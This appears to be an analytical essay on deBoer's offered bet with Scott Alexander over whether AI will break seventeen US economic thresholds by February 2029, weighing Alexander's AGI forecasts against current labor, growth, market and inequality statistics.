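DeBoer's main demand is that people who predict upheaval should have to show it. About two weeks before the offer, he wrote that in 2026 he did not want to hear another word about what AI was going to do, and that he wanted proof of what it was already doing. In his view, a technology that really transforms life "insists upon itself". If indoor plumbing vanished tomorrow, he argued, nobody would need an essay in the *New York Times* to explain why it had mattered.

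Plumbing is a less helpful example than he thinks. People in the 1840s did need persuading. The reformer Edwin Chadwick spent much of that decade arguing that British towns should build sewers and supply piped water, often against property owners who did not want to pay. Plumbing seems obvious to people who have always had it. One of deBoer's own readers made this objection under the February essay, pointing out that nobody in 1880 could have seen that the automobile would transform transport, and that early refrigerators had serious competition from the icebox. (Karl Benz did not patent his car until 1886, but the point survives.)

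DeBoer's earlier essay makes the problem worse. In it, he granted that it was still very early in the history of LLMs, and he praised the automobile for remaking the American landscape "within a quarter-century" of becoming a mass consumer product. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by that standard AI has until 2047, but the wager closes a little over six years after ChatGPT's release. In 1914, six years after Ford introduced the Model T, the US had fewer than two million cars for about a hundred million people, so an observer would have seen some cars but little of the transformation deBoer praised.

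DeBoer's demand that people discuss only what AI has already done would rule out every forecast about AI, including his own that tomorrow will resemble today. The demand is reasonable when a company says its product can replace lawyers now, but it doesn't work for a warning, which is meant to come before the proof. He can fairly ask forecasters for reasons, a date and a statement of what would prove them wrong. His wager requires the last two, which makes it considerably better than "show me", though it also invites the kind of forecast his demand would rule out.

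### Three years or eight

DeBoer's view in the interview was milder than his essays might suggest. TBPN Digest reports that he expects AI to be meaningful, eliminate some jobs and matter culturally, but not to remake human life fundamentally. He put no date on that view, and Kling noticed the mismatch with the bet's three-year term. Kling considered deBoer a modest favorite over three years but thought that "many or all of his benchmarks will fall" in six or eight, in which case "skepticism is the wrong place to stand". Kling relied mostly on his impression of students at the University of Austin, who were already using OpenClaw, an AI agent that had not existed a few weeks earlier. He expected them to far outperform today's workforce.

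Kling is right that a win in 2029 would be weak evidence about the 2030s. But over eight years the economy would exceed some of deBoer's limits even without AI, because he chose them for a three-year bet. Productivity would pass the 20% limit if it grew by 2.3% a year, which is slower than the rate TBPN Digest gives for 2025. GDP would pass the 35% limit if it grew by about 3.8% a year, which is fast for the US but which it has sustained before. A test of deBoer's longer-term skepticism would therefore need higher limits as well as a later deadline.

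## How did Alexander respond, and do his forecasts commit him to accepting?

Alexander turned down the three-year bet. In his reply, quoted by Precariat Musings, he wrote that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects as profound as the ones deBoer had listed might take a few years more. He offered a ten-year bet instead: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

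Alexander must have replied within days, because deBoer was already complaining about the answer in his 18 February interview. The summary in TBPN Digest gives substantially the same account, reporting that Alexander "balked" at three years and suggested ten, and that the bet "remains unsettled".

As far as the two accounts show, Alexander made a counter-offer, and he and deBoer did not agree on a bet. Precariat Musings describes his reply as an acceptance with a condition attached, which is generous, because a bet that closes in 2036 is a different bet. DeBoer plainly did not feel that anyone had accepted his offer, and neither account reports that he took up the later date. Both accounts are second-hand, and Precariat Musings does not say where Alexander posted his reply, so that newsletter is the only source for its exact wording.

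### The 2036 counter-offer

DeBoer treated the later date as a retreat. A better reason to refuse it was that, given more time, ordinary growth could break limits chosen for three years. Over ten years, productivity would need to grow by only a little over 1.8% a year to break them, and GDP by just over 3%. Kling's six or eight years have the same problem.

Neither account mentions any attempt to agree on higher limits.

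### What Alexander forecast in June

Alexander published *My AI Opinions* on 11 June 2026, almost four months after the offer. He said he had recently had "a minor spat" with someone who misinterpreted his views on AI, and wanted a list he could point people to. He did not name the person, and there is no good reason to assume it was deBoer. The post does not mention the wager, but it contains most of the numbers needed to judge whether he should have accepted it.

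Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs. He also gives a "superhuman gap", the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

| Forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
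| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |
| Superhuman gap | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |

He left out the last figure for diffusion because he thinks that by then other changes would have made the idea obsolete.

His case for early AGI is that AI is already, in one sense, clever enough for most office work. He thinks its remaining faults, which are confusion, poor awareness of its situation, hallucination and a lack of initiative, are improving quickly. He relies partly on measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which show that the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing exponentially. If the trend continues, AI would pass human performance near the early end of his range. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward further, though he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. But progress could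 stall because AI cannot learn continuously on the job, or because of a worldwide shortage of computing power that he expects around 2028. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

To estimate how long AI will take to spread, he starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. He halves that to about 10 years because AI has spread faster than the PC so far.

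In the single scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and spreads until it has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. February 2029 is two years before AGI in that scenario, so an economy that met all seventeen of deBoer's conditions then would be roughly what Alexander expects.

### From the forecasts to the wager

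The most likely course is only one possibility, and a bet depends on all of them. A rough way to use his figures is to multiply the two 25% chances. If the date of AGI tells us nothing about how fast it will spread, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and then takes less than three years to do half of knowledge work is

0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

That would happen by about the end of 2030, and the wager closes almost two years before then. (If "by 2027" means by the *start* of 2027, the three years end at the start of 2030, which is still too late.)

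The chance must be lower for February 2029. His post gives no figure for that date, but distributing each 25% evenly over its period gives a crude estimate. AGI that arrived by the end of 2027 would then have about 1.9 years on average to spread before the wager closed, and the chance of a gap that short is about 16%. A quarter of 16% is 4%, and AGI arriving in 2028 or early 2029 adds very little. The 4% is probably too high, since a gap of a few months is surely less likely than a gap of nearly three years.

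The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence, because Alexander thinks AGI could speed up its own adoption. A company that buys computers has to hire people to install and secure them, but AGI could do that work itself. He says this consideration "dominates" once AI is superintelligent. If AGI came in 2027 because AI had started improving itself rapidly, superintelligence might follow within months and the gap could be short. But an early arrival could also lengthen the gap, because regulators and employers would have had less time to prepare and computing power might be scarce.

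Alexander's figures for 2027 and 2034 suggest about a 29% chance of AGI by February 2029. Even if AGI spread instantly whenever it arrived, the chance that AI was doing half of knowledge work on the closing day would be no higher than that. Accepting deBoer's even odds would require a chance above 50%.

### Smaller changes could also win the bet

None of these percentages is Alexander's chance of winning, because one of deBoer's conditions could be broken without AI doing half of all knowledge work. For example, one occupation could lose half its jobs, or productivity could grow by 21% over three years. A Manifold trader complained that Alexander could win on the occupational condition alone, even if everything else went as deBoer predicted. Alexander could also win because of a financial crash.

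The employment conditions might hold even if AI did half of knowledge work, because employers could keep staff on for other tasks.

Alexander's June forecasts omit much of what is needed to assess the wager. He gave no probability that translators would lose half their jobs or that productivity would grow by more than 20%. To get from the 4% estimate to 50%, another 46 percentage points would have to come from modest AI disruption and bad luck. That is possible, since any of the seventeen conditions could fail by bad luck, but nothing Alexander wrote in June commits him to a probability that high.

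Alexander's figures are also conditional on no catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, but deBoer's terms make no exception for either. A pause would make Alexander less likely to win than his figures imply, while a nuclear war would probably win him the bet.

Someone with Alexander's views has another reason to hesitate, even if he puts his chance of winning slightly above 50%. If he wins because AI has caused a boom, any shares he owns will probably have gained far more than $5,000, and if he wins because society has collapsed, the money may be worth very little. He would be most likely to lose in an ordinary economy, where $5,000 would still be worth about what it is now. But reputation probably matters more than the stake to two writers with large audiences.

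### The bets readers offered in June

Some of Alexander's readers reacted to the June post much as deBoer had reacted to *AI 2027*. One argued that if AGI arrived in 2027, employment in "knowledge" fields should be collapsing by the end of that year. Alexander put the chance of AGI by then at 25%, so the reader proposed a bet at 3:1 odds, in which Alexander would either lose $1,000 or win $3,000.

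Those odds are fair for a bet on whether AGI arrives, because a 25% chance of winning $3,000 balances a 75% chance of losing $1,000. But the reader wanted to bet on jobs. If the chance of a collapse were as high as 6.25%, Alexander would lose $750 on average at those odds, and he would need 15:1 to break even. Other readers noticed the problem. One multiplied the two forecasts and got the same 6.25% for half of knowledge work by 2030, and another distinguished between what AI "can do" and what it "does do".

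Someone in the same discussion proposed a milder bet, again at 3:1, that employment in knowledge fields would fall by 5% by the end of 2027. They had divided a 50% loss of jobs evenly over ten years, which assumes that AGI has already arrived and that jobs then disappear at a steady rate. As someone replied, a few years of little change could easily come before a rapid change. A different participant thought a 10% fall by about 2030 would be a more reasonable bet.

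One person later offered to bet $10 against $10,000 that unemployment among college graduates, then about 3%, would rise above 20% by the end of 2027. Anyone who thinks the chance is better than about one in a thousand should want the $10 side, so taking it would be almost no evidence that a person expects mass unemployment.

The same readers disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. One thought that Anthropic's Claude Fable met Alexander's definition. Another replied that it did not, because it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense. They disagreed even though Alexander's definition is more precise than most and they could all use the model. DeBoer had expected a bet on AGI to cause this kind of dispute.

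Alexander's colleagues may have been more willing to bet on growth. One of deBoer's readers described a bet with the AI Futures Project team, made "back when they were accepting them", that real US GDP would not grow by more than 20% a year on average over any five-year period ending by 2030. That is nearly twice the annual growth needed to break deBoer's GDP ceiling. The reader did not mention the odds, so the bet is only weak evidence of how likely the team thought such growth was.

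### Was Alexander inconsistent?

If the world had followed *AI 2027* on schedule, deBoer would have lost badly. In the ending where humans keep control, robots are common by 2029 and AI has found cures for many diseases. It is hard to imagine productivity growing by less than 20% over three years in that world. DeBoer could fairly ask why Alexander, who helped write the scenario, would not bet on even a much weaker version of it.

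Alexander answers that he never thought the scenario was the most likely outcome. In a footnote to the June post, he points to what he said when it came out, including that there was "only like 20% chance things go as fast as our scenario says". He had also said that he and several others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Both remarks predate deBoer's offer, so he did not invent them to get out of it.

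With a 20% chance of winning, Alexander would lose $3,000 on average on an even bet of $5,000. His chance could be higher than 20%, because events could move more slowly than in *AI 2027* and still break one of the wager's conditions. But a person can publish a scenario because a 20% chance of it is alarming and still refuse an even bet on it without hypocrisy, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

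DeBoer has a stronger case against the way Alexander describes the difference. In the June footnote, Alexander calls the *AI 2027* timeline "slightly faster than my median". His median is 2034, and seven years is more than a slight difference for a scenario named after a year. It moves the warning from the current presidential term to the one after next. People who knew Alexander mainly through the scenario had good reason to think he expected upheaval much sooner than he did.

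His own dates also don't quite fit together. In February, he said that AGI would probably come in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take "a few years" more, which is consistent with a bet closing in 2036. In June, his median for the diffusion gap alone was ten years. The crude method used above for 2029 gives only about a 19% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by February 2036. In his most likely scenario, half of all jobs are automated in the late 2030s, after his proposed bet would have closed. By June, his counter-offer therefore looked rather bold as a bet on automation, though ordinary growth over ten years would have helped him considerably.

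This makes deBoer's charge of retreat less convincing. Someone seeking a safe position would not normally choose a date by which his own forecasts make the main event unlikely. It seems more likely that Alexander answered quickly, with a sense that the mid-2030s were about right, and worked out the numbers later.

Alexander could have answered more usefully by keeping deBoer's date and asking for uneven stakes. Unlike his request for seven more years, the odds he asked for would have indicated how likely he thought it was that a condition of the bet would be broken by February 2029.

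### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

In June, Alexander wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's current timelines, and that he sided with Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He said this was because he tended to agree with Lifland in conversation, could not fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that shortages of computing power would not slow progress, and had some "cowardly" deference to outside opinion. His median of 2034 was close to Lifland's January estimate of about 2035.

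The group has since moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author with the earliest dates had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

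Beating top experts at virtually everything is a harder test than doing 90% of knowledge work jobs, so anyone who accepts even the lowest of these figures should put the chance of AGI as Alexander defines it by the end of 2027 at 35% or more, well above his 25%. Siding with the more cautious members of the group no longer helps him much, because they have changed their forecasts too. Since he mostly defers to the group, he should revise his June figures, which predate these changes.

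That would still not be enough to make deBoer's bet attractive. If Alexander raised his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 to 65% and kept his 25% chance of a diffusion gap under three years, the product would be about 16%, again for the end of 2030. Even if he were certain of AGI by the end of 2027, the product would be only 25%.

The main question now is whether he would also shorten his estimate of the diffusion gap. He wrote in June that superintelligent AI could largely organize its own adoption, and the November forecasts imply a much higher chance that such AI will exist before the wager closes. But to get above 50% from automation alone, with a 65% chance of AGI arriving at the end of 2027, he would have to be about 77% sure that AI would take over half of knowledge work in little more than a year. In June he gave that only a 25% chance of happening within three years.

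## How far is the US economy from breaking each condition?

In November 2026, US unemployment was slightly lower than when deBoer made his offer nine months earlier. All of his conditions held comfortably except the one on occupational categories, whose status depends on what counts as a category. Some are much closer to breaking than others. A stock market crash somewhat worse than the one in 2008 would break his limit on share prices. Breaking his limit on programmers' pay would take a collapse unlike anything in the modern wage records.

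### The limits and the latest figures

Eight of the conditions set a level that a statistic must stay above or below, wherever it started.

| Statistic | Recent level | Limit | Nearest US precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% in January 2026, 4.0% in November | 18% or lower | 14.8% in April 2020, about 25% in 1933 |
| Labor force participation, ages 25–54 | About 84% | 68% or higher | Just under 80% in April 2020, below 68% in the early 1950s |
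| Median Fortune 500 profit margin | Probably 5–10% | 2% to 35% | All 500 companies together made less than 1% in 2008 |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | A little under 30% | 65% or lower | Under 20% at the peak of the dot-com boom |
| College wage premium | About 66% | 30% or higher | About 40% around 1980 |
| Gini coefficient for household income | About 0.49 | Below 0.60 | 0.494 in 2021 |
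| Top 1%'s share of income | 9% to 21%, depending on the method | Below 35% | About 24% in 1928 |
| Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | 14% to 20%, depending on the method | Below 30% | About 25% in 1929 |

The other eight limit how much a statistic can change, or how fast. To turn a three-year change into a steady annual rate, take the cube root of the ratio between the end and the start. For GDP, the ceiling and the floor work out as

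1.35^(1/3) − 1 = 0.105, or growth of 10.5% a year

0.70^(1/3) − 1 = −0.112, or a fall of 11.2% a year.

The same calculation gives the other annual rates below.

| Statistic | Starting point or latest reading | Change that breaks the limit | Steady annual rate | Nearest US precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, after inflation | Up about 1.6% between the first and third quarters of 2026 | Above +35% | +10.5% | About +36% in 1933–36, roughly +25% in 1949–52 |
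| | | Below −30% | −11.2% | About −26% in 1929–33 |
| Nonfarm labor productivity | Up 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Above +20%, or +8% in one year | +6.3% | Between +10% and +15% in the best three-year periods since 1947 |
| S&P 500 | About 6,900 in February 2026 | Above +225% | +48% | About +120% in 1995–98 |
| | | Below −60% | −26% | About −47% in 2006–09 |
| Consumer prices | Up about 3.7% over the latest year | Average above 18% or below −2% a year | As stated | Close to +18% a year in 1917–20, about −9% a year in 1930–32 |
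| Professional and business services jobs | 22.6 million in October 2026 | Below −35% | −13.4% | About −10% in spring 2020 |
| Jobs in the five named professions | Roughly 5.5 million | Below −45% | −18% | Nothing comparable |
| Median computer and mathematical wage, after inflation | $105,850 in May 2024 | Below −60% | −26% | Nothing comparable |
| Median household income divided by the mean | About 0.7 in 2024 | Below −40% | −16% | A fall of about 22% since 1967 |

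### Unemployment and people who stop looking

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.3% in January, the newest figure deBoer could have seen when he wrote his terms. The bureau reported 4.4% for February, and the rate has drifted down since. About 6.9 million people were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). If the labor force stayed the same size, that number would have to reach about 31 million by January 2029 to break the limit, an average increase of more than 900,000 a month.

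An unemployment rate of 18% would be higher than any in the official monthly series, which starts in 1948. The rate peaked at 10.8% in late 1982 and at 10.0% in October 2009, after the 2008 financial crisis. It was last above 18% in the 1930s, but the exact years depend on whether people on government work-relief programs count as employed. The usual estimates count them as unemployed and put the rate above 18% in every year from 1932 to 1935 and again in 1938. If they count as employed, the rate was above 18% only in 1932 and 1933.

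The official unemployment rate of 14.8% in April 2020 understates how close the economy came to deBoer's limit. BLS warned at the time that interviewers had recorded many people as employed but absent from work when their workplaces had shut. Counting them as unemployed would have added almost five percentage points, bringing the rate to nearly 20%.

The unemployment rate can also fall while employers are cutting jobs, because it leaves out anyone who isn't looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, describes a mild case. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell by a tenth of a point because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. It had shrunk by a million over the year. Economists had expected about 90,000 new jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*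 (2026).

DeBoer's participation condition covers this gap, and he sensibly limited it to ages 25 to 54, which leaves out most students and retirees. The rate for everyone aged 16 and over was 61.8% in November, so he would have lost the bet on the first day if he had included all of them. But the threshold is so low that participation would have to fall by 16 points to breach it. Roughly 21 million of the about 130 million Americans in that age group would have to stop working and stop looking for work. The rate was last that low in the early 1950s, when most married women did not have paid jobs. In the worst month of the pandemic, it fell by only about three points.

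### Growth and productivity

Growth had almost stopped just before the offer. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives an annual rate of 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025. Growth recovered to 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, which includes deBoer's starting month. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third.

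These are annualized rates, meaning the growth the economy would achieve if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. Over the two quarters after the starting one, GDP actually rose by

1.022^(1/4) × 1.043^(1/4) − 1 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

If GDP kept growing at its third-quarter pace until the end of 2028, it would finish about 12% above its starting level. That would be excellent growth for three years, but only about a third of the increase needed to reach the ceiling.

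The US has passed deBoer's ceiling before, but in unusual circumstances. Output grew by about 36% from 1933 to 1936, as the country recovered from the Depression, and by about 64% from 1940 to 1943, as it armed for war. The fastest three-year growth since then was roughly 25%, around the Korean War. One trader on Manifold challenged others to name a developed economy that had grown by more than 10% in a year since the 1990s without rebounding from a crisis. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, but largely because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there on paper. China is a better example of real growth at this speed. Its economy grew by about 43% from 2004 to 2007, though it was much poorer than the US and could copy technology from elsewhere.

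The productivity limit is easier to reach than the GDP ceiling. GDP depends on hours worked as well as output per hour. If productivity rose by exactly 20%, hours would still have to rise by about 12.5% to bring total output up by 35%:

1.35 / 1.20 = 1.125.

This is approximate because nonfarm productivity excludes government, among other things. Hours worked in the US are growing far more slowly than that, and an AI boom is unlikely to speed up their growth. So in nearly any boom that came near the GDP ceiling, deBoer would already have lost on productivity.

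DeBoer could also lose on productivity in a slump. If the country produced the same output with 17% fewer work hours, output per hour would rise by 20%. Mass layoffs caused by automation could break the productivity limit at about the same time as the unemployment limit, or sooner if many laid-off workers stopped looking for work. Manifold traders rate productivity as the second most likely condition to fail, after the occupational one, which seems right.

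Productivity growth has slowed since the offer, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported growth of 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a trade newsletter's summary of the same release, also gives growth in the annual average, which was 2.2%. The 2.7% for 2025 that came up in deBoer's interview falls between the two. He could have meant either measure by an "individual year", and both are far below 8%.

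The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Growth rose to 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

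Productivity rose by about 1.2% between the first and third quarters of 2026. To break the three-year limit, it would now have to grow by about 7.8% a year and finish 2028 at 20% above its first-quarter level. Steady growth at that rate would almost break the one-year limit of 8% too. The fastest modern growth in a single year was about 6%, in the year to early 2010, when employers coming out of the recession raised output while employing fewer people.

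### Share prices, inflation and profits

The S&P 500 stood at about 6,900 in February 2026, so deBoer would lose if it closed below roughly 2,760 or above roughly 22,400. The upper limit is remote, because reaching it would take a 225% rise in three years, and the index has only a little more than doubled in its best three-year periods since the Second World War. Even someone who bought at the bottom of the market in 1932 would not have made 225% by the same date in 1935.

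The lower limit is much closer. The index fell by 57% from its peak in October 2007 to its low in March 2009. Measured over exactly three years, as the wager requires, the worst fall since the 1940s was about 47%, from March 2006 to March 2009. Share prices fell by about three quarters from September 1929 to September 1932. Shares were expensive relative to company earnings in early 2026, by the usual measures, so they had further to fall than in most years. A 60% crash is still very unlikely, but it would be only moderately worse than one that most adults remember. A large part of the market's value now depends on hopes for AI, and a crash that large would count against deBoer whether it came from the collapse of those hopes or from a banking crisis.

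Inflation has risen since the offer. Consumer prices went up by about 2.4% in the year to January 2026, and Rainey gives a rate of 3.7% for the latest year. The limit is an average of 18% a year for three years, which would raise prices by about 64%:

1.18 × 1.18 × 1.18 = 1.643.

If inflation is 3.7% in the first of the three years, it would have to average more than 25% over the other two to break the ceiling. The US last had three years of inflation close to 18% during and just after the First World War. The worst three years of the 1970s and early 1980s averaged about 12%. The floor is closer in percentage points, but a first year at 3.7% would make it harder to reach too, because prices would have to fall by almost 5% a year in both 2027 and 2028. Prices have not fallen that fast since the early 1930s.

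The Fortune 500's median profit margin is more likely to fall below the 2% floor than to reach the 35% ceiling. On the 2025 list, the companies' combined profits were about 9% of their revenue. The median is usually lower, because a few very profitable technology companies pull up the total. For the median to reach 35%, half the list would have to be about as profitable as Microsoft, and the list is full of grocers, insurers and drug distributors that keep a few cents of each dollar. In 2008, the combined margin fell below 1%, but much of the loss came from a handful of firms, above all the insurer AIG, and the typical company did considerably better. Using the median therefore protects deBoer from a crisis concentrated in a few large companies.

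The limit on the five largest companies is hard to break for a similar arithmetical reason. After a long rise, they hold almost 30% of the index's value. If the other companies' shares stood still, the top five would have to become between four and five times as valuable to reach 65%, which would roughly double the whole index.

### White-collar jobs and pay

Employment in professional and business services has risen since the offer. This industry group includes law firms, consultancies and software contractors, as well as cleaners, security guards and temporary staff. *Current Employment Statistics (CES)*, a summary of federal data for August 2025, shows a slight fall of 68,000 jobs over twelve months. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the group then reached a low of 22.335 million jobs in October 2025 and had added 269,000 by October 2026, including 70,000 in the last month.

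Employment in the group would have to fall to about 14.6 million, a level last seen in the late 1990s, to break the 35% limit. That would mean losing about 300,000 jobs a month from now until the start of 2029. The group lost roughly a tenth of its jobs in spring 2020 and slightly less in the recession of 2008–09.

The condition on software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is harder to follow month by month, because the monthly employer survey counts jobs by industry. Four industries give a rough idea:

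| Industry | Jobs in October 2025 | Jobs in October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| Accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Management, scientific and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| All four | 6,594,500 | 6,636,900 | +0.6% |

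These industries employ a different set of people from deBoer's five professions. A law firm's receptionist counts under legal services, and a programmer at a bank does not count under computer systems design. An industry could also keep its total steady while replacing one kind of worker with another. Still, if the professions were on course to lose 45% of their jobs by 2029, some of that loss would probably show in these figures by now, and the only decline is small. A related industry, which runs data centers and hosts websites, shrank by 5.4%, but it has fewer than half a million jobs.

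BLS counted roughly 5.5 million jobs in the five professions in 2024, including the self-employed, so deBoer's limit allows about 2.5 million of them to disappear. Software developers and accountants make up well over half the total. Writers make up only a few percent, so every professional writer could lose their job without noticeably affecting this condition.

The pay condition is even looser. BLS put the median wage in computer and mathematical occupations at $105,850 in May 2024. DeBoer would lose on this condition only if that wage fell by 60%, to about $42,300 in the same dollars, which is well below the 2024 median of $49,500 for all American workers. Pay ordinarily erodes far more slowly than that. Across the private sector, hourly wages rose by 3.0% in the year to November, about 0.7 points less than prices.

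The college wage premium is one of the nearer limits. In 2024, the median full-time worker over 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's earned $1,543 a week, 66% more than the $930 earned by one who had only finished high school. The premium would drop to the 30% limit if college graduates' pay fell by 22% or high school graduates' pay rose by 28%, with the other group's pay unchanged. The premium was near the limit around 1980, at about 40%, but it took decades to rise to its present level.

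DeBoer's wording doesn't specify whether "bachelor's degree holders" include people who went on to become doctors or lawyers. Including them raises the premium to 80% or more, so it would have further to fall before breaking the condition. DeBoer is fairly safe even on the ordinary reading, which excludes them.

### Which measure of inequality?

Whether the inequality conditions are met can depend more on which data series is used than on changes in the economy. The Census Bureau's Gini coefficient for household income rose from about 0.40 in 1967 to about 0.49 in 2024. To reach 0.60 by 2029, it would have to rise by more than it did over those 57 years.

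But the Census figure includes Social Security and other cash benefits. The Congressional Budget Office put the coefficient for market income, which excludes government benefits, at 0.59 as long ago as 2007. On a measure like this, the US could have reached or passed deBoer's limit before he made the offer. He surely meant the Census series, which is what most people mean by the US Gini coefficient, but he could easily have named it.

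Economists disagree even more about the top 1%'s share of income. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that the group receives about a fifth of national income before tax. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who treat unreported income and benefits differently, get about 14% before tax and 9% after. This dispute hardly affects the wager, because all these estimates are far below 35%.

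The choice of method matters more for wealth. The Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts give the top 0.1% about 14% of household wealth, while Saez and Zucman's method gives closer to 20%. If everyone else's wealth stayed the same, the top 0.1% would have to become about 2.6 times as rich to reach 30% on the Federal Reserve's figures, but only about 1.7 times as rich on Saez and Zucman's. The very rich hold much of their wealth in shares, so a stock market boom concentrated in a few companies could plausibly produce the smaller increase. But the boom would also raise the value of many other people's pensions and savings, which would slow the rise in the top 0.1%'s share.

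The last inequality condition, on the ratio of median to mean household income, is nearly impossible to break. For the ratio to fall by 40% while the median stayed the same, the mean would have to rise by two thirds. National income would have to grow by roughly as much, far beyond the GDP ceiling. If the mean rose by 35% instead, the median would have to fall by 19%, and the economy would almost certainly break another of deBoer's limits first.

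### Could an ordinary disaster have broken the limits?

DeBoer argued under Kling's post that a disaster unrelated to AI could break tighter limits, and the historical record mostly supports him. He would have won any three-year bet of this kind since 1960 on the conditions for jobs, output, share prices and inflation, despite two oil shocks, the crash of 2008 and a pandemic. He would have lost on unemployment, share prices and falling consumer prices during the Great Depression, and on GDP growth during the mobilization for the Second World War.

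The defense is less convincing for the 18% unemployment figure, because this condition applies only on the closing day. Unemployment was above 12% in just two months of the official series, April and May 2020, and it had fallen to 6.2% by February 2021. With a 12% limit, deBoer would have lost only if a similar pandemic had struck almost exactly at the deadline or the country had fallen into a long depression. That limit would also have covered much of the range Amodei had warned about. DeBoer could have accepted it at little extra risk and made the offer much more interesting to the other side.

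He had even more room to tighten the other limits. The worst fall in GDP since quarterly records began in 1947 was about 9%, in the first half of 2020, and the economy recovered most of it within months. No postwar recession would have broken a floor of −15%. The upper limits need a different justification, because disasters short of a world war don't make an economy grow by 35% or share prices more than triple. Even a 150% ceiling on the rise in share prices would have been higher than any three-year gain since the Second World War.

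### Which figures will exist on 14 February 2029?

The closing day is a Wednesday, so the stock market will be open and anyone can look up the two S&P 500 conditions that evening. BLS plans to publish its January 2027 jobs report on 5 February and its February report on 5 March, according to Money Tracker Daily. If it follows a similar schedule in 2029, the newest figures available at the deadline for unemployment, participation, and professional and business services would be for January, making them about a month old. However, the January 2026 report came out on 11 February, and if the January 2029 report came out a few days later than that, only December's figures would be available.

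BLS usually publishes January's consumer prices around the middle of February, so that release could fall on either side of the deadline. The first estimate of GDP for the last quarter of 2028 should be out in late January, but the figure for the quarter containing the deadline will not appear until about the end of April. If the two men used the January estimate, the official comparison would cover eleven quarters instead of twelve, and GDP would have to grow about 11.5% a year to break the ceiling.

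The bureau also revises its early estimates. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth for the quarter at 1.5%, and the bureau now puts it at 2.2%. A revision of that size changes the level of GDP by less than 0.2%, which is too little to matter when the limits are this wide.

BLS normally publishes fourth-quarter productivity in early February, but in 2026 it did not do so until 5 March. A similar delay in 2029 would leave the productivity condition, the one a boom is most likely to break, without its final quarter of data. The Federal Reserve publishes its wealth accounts about three months after each quarter ends, so the available data would probably run only through September 2028. BLS's quarterly earnings data, the natural source for the college premium, should be available through December 2028.

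The annual statistics will be much further behind. The latest figures for household incomes and the Gini coefficient will be for 2027, as will most companies' profits on the latest Fortune 500 list. Estimates of top incomes that rely on tax returns can take even longer. The latest results from the detailed wage survey will probably be for May 2027, so programmers' real pay would have to fall at an annual rate of about 52% for the computer wage condition to fail on the figures available at the deadline.

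## How likely is deBoer to win, and where is he most exposed?

DeBoer's chances depend mostly on what "occupational category" means. If it means one of the broad groups BLS sorts American workers into, he is a strong favorite, because the other sixteen conditions are all far from being violated. If it means any occupation BLS publishes a figure for, he could lose because of a job that only a few hundred people do. In February 2026, traders on Manifold and the economist Arnold Kling both put his chances at about 60%, which is reasonable for someone unsure which meaning would prevail.

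### What counts as an occupational category?

Federal agencies share the Standard Occupational Classification, which groups narrow occupations into broader ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the number of entries at each level. The examples below come from the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which reports the results of its employer survey for May 2025.

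| Level | Entries | Example | Jobs in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 | Computer and mathematical occupations | 5,260,110 |
| Minor group | 98 | Computer occupations | 4,827,720 |
| Broad occupation | 459 | Software and web developers, programmers, and testers | 2,150,380 |
| Detailed occupation | 867 | Computer programmers | 92,230 |

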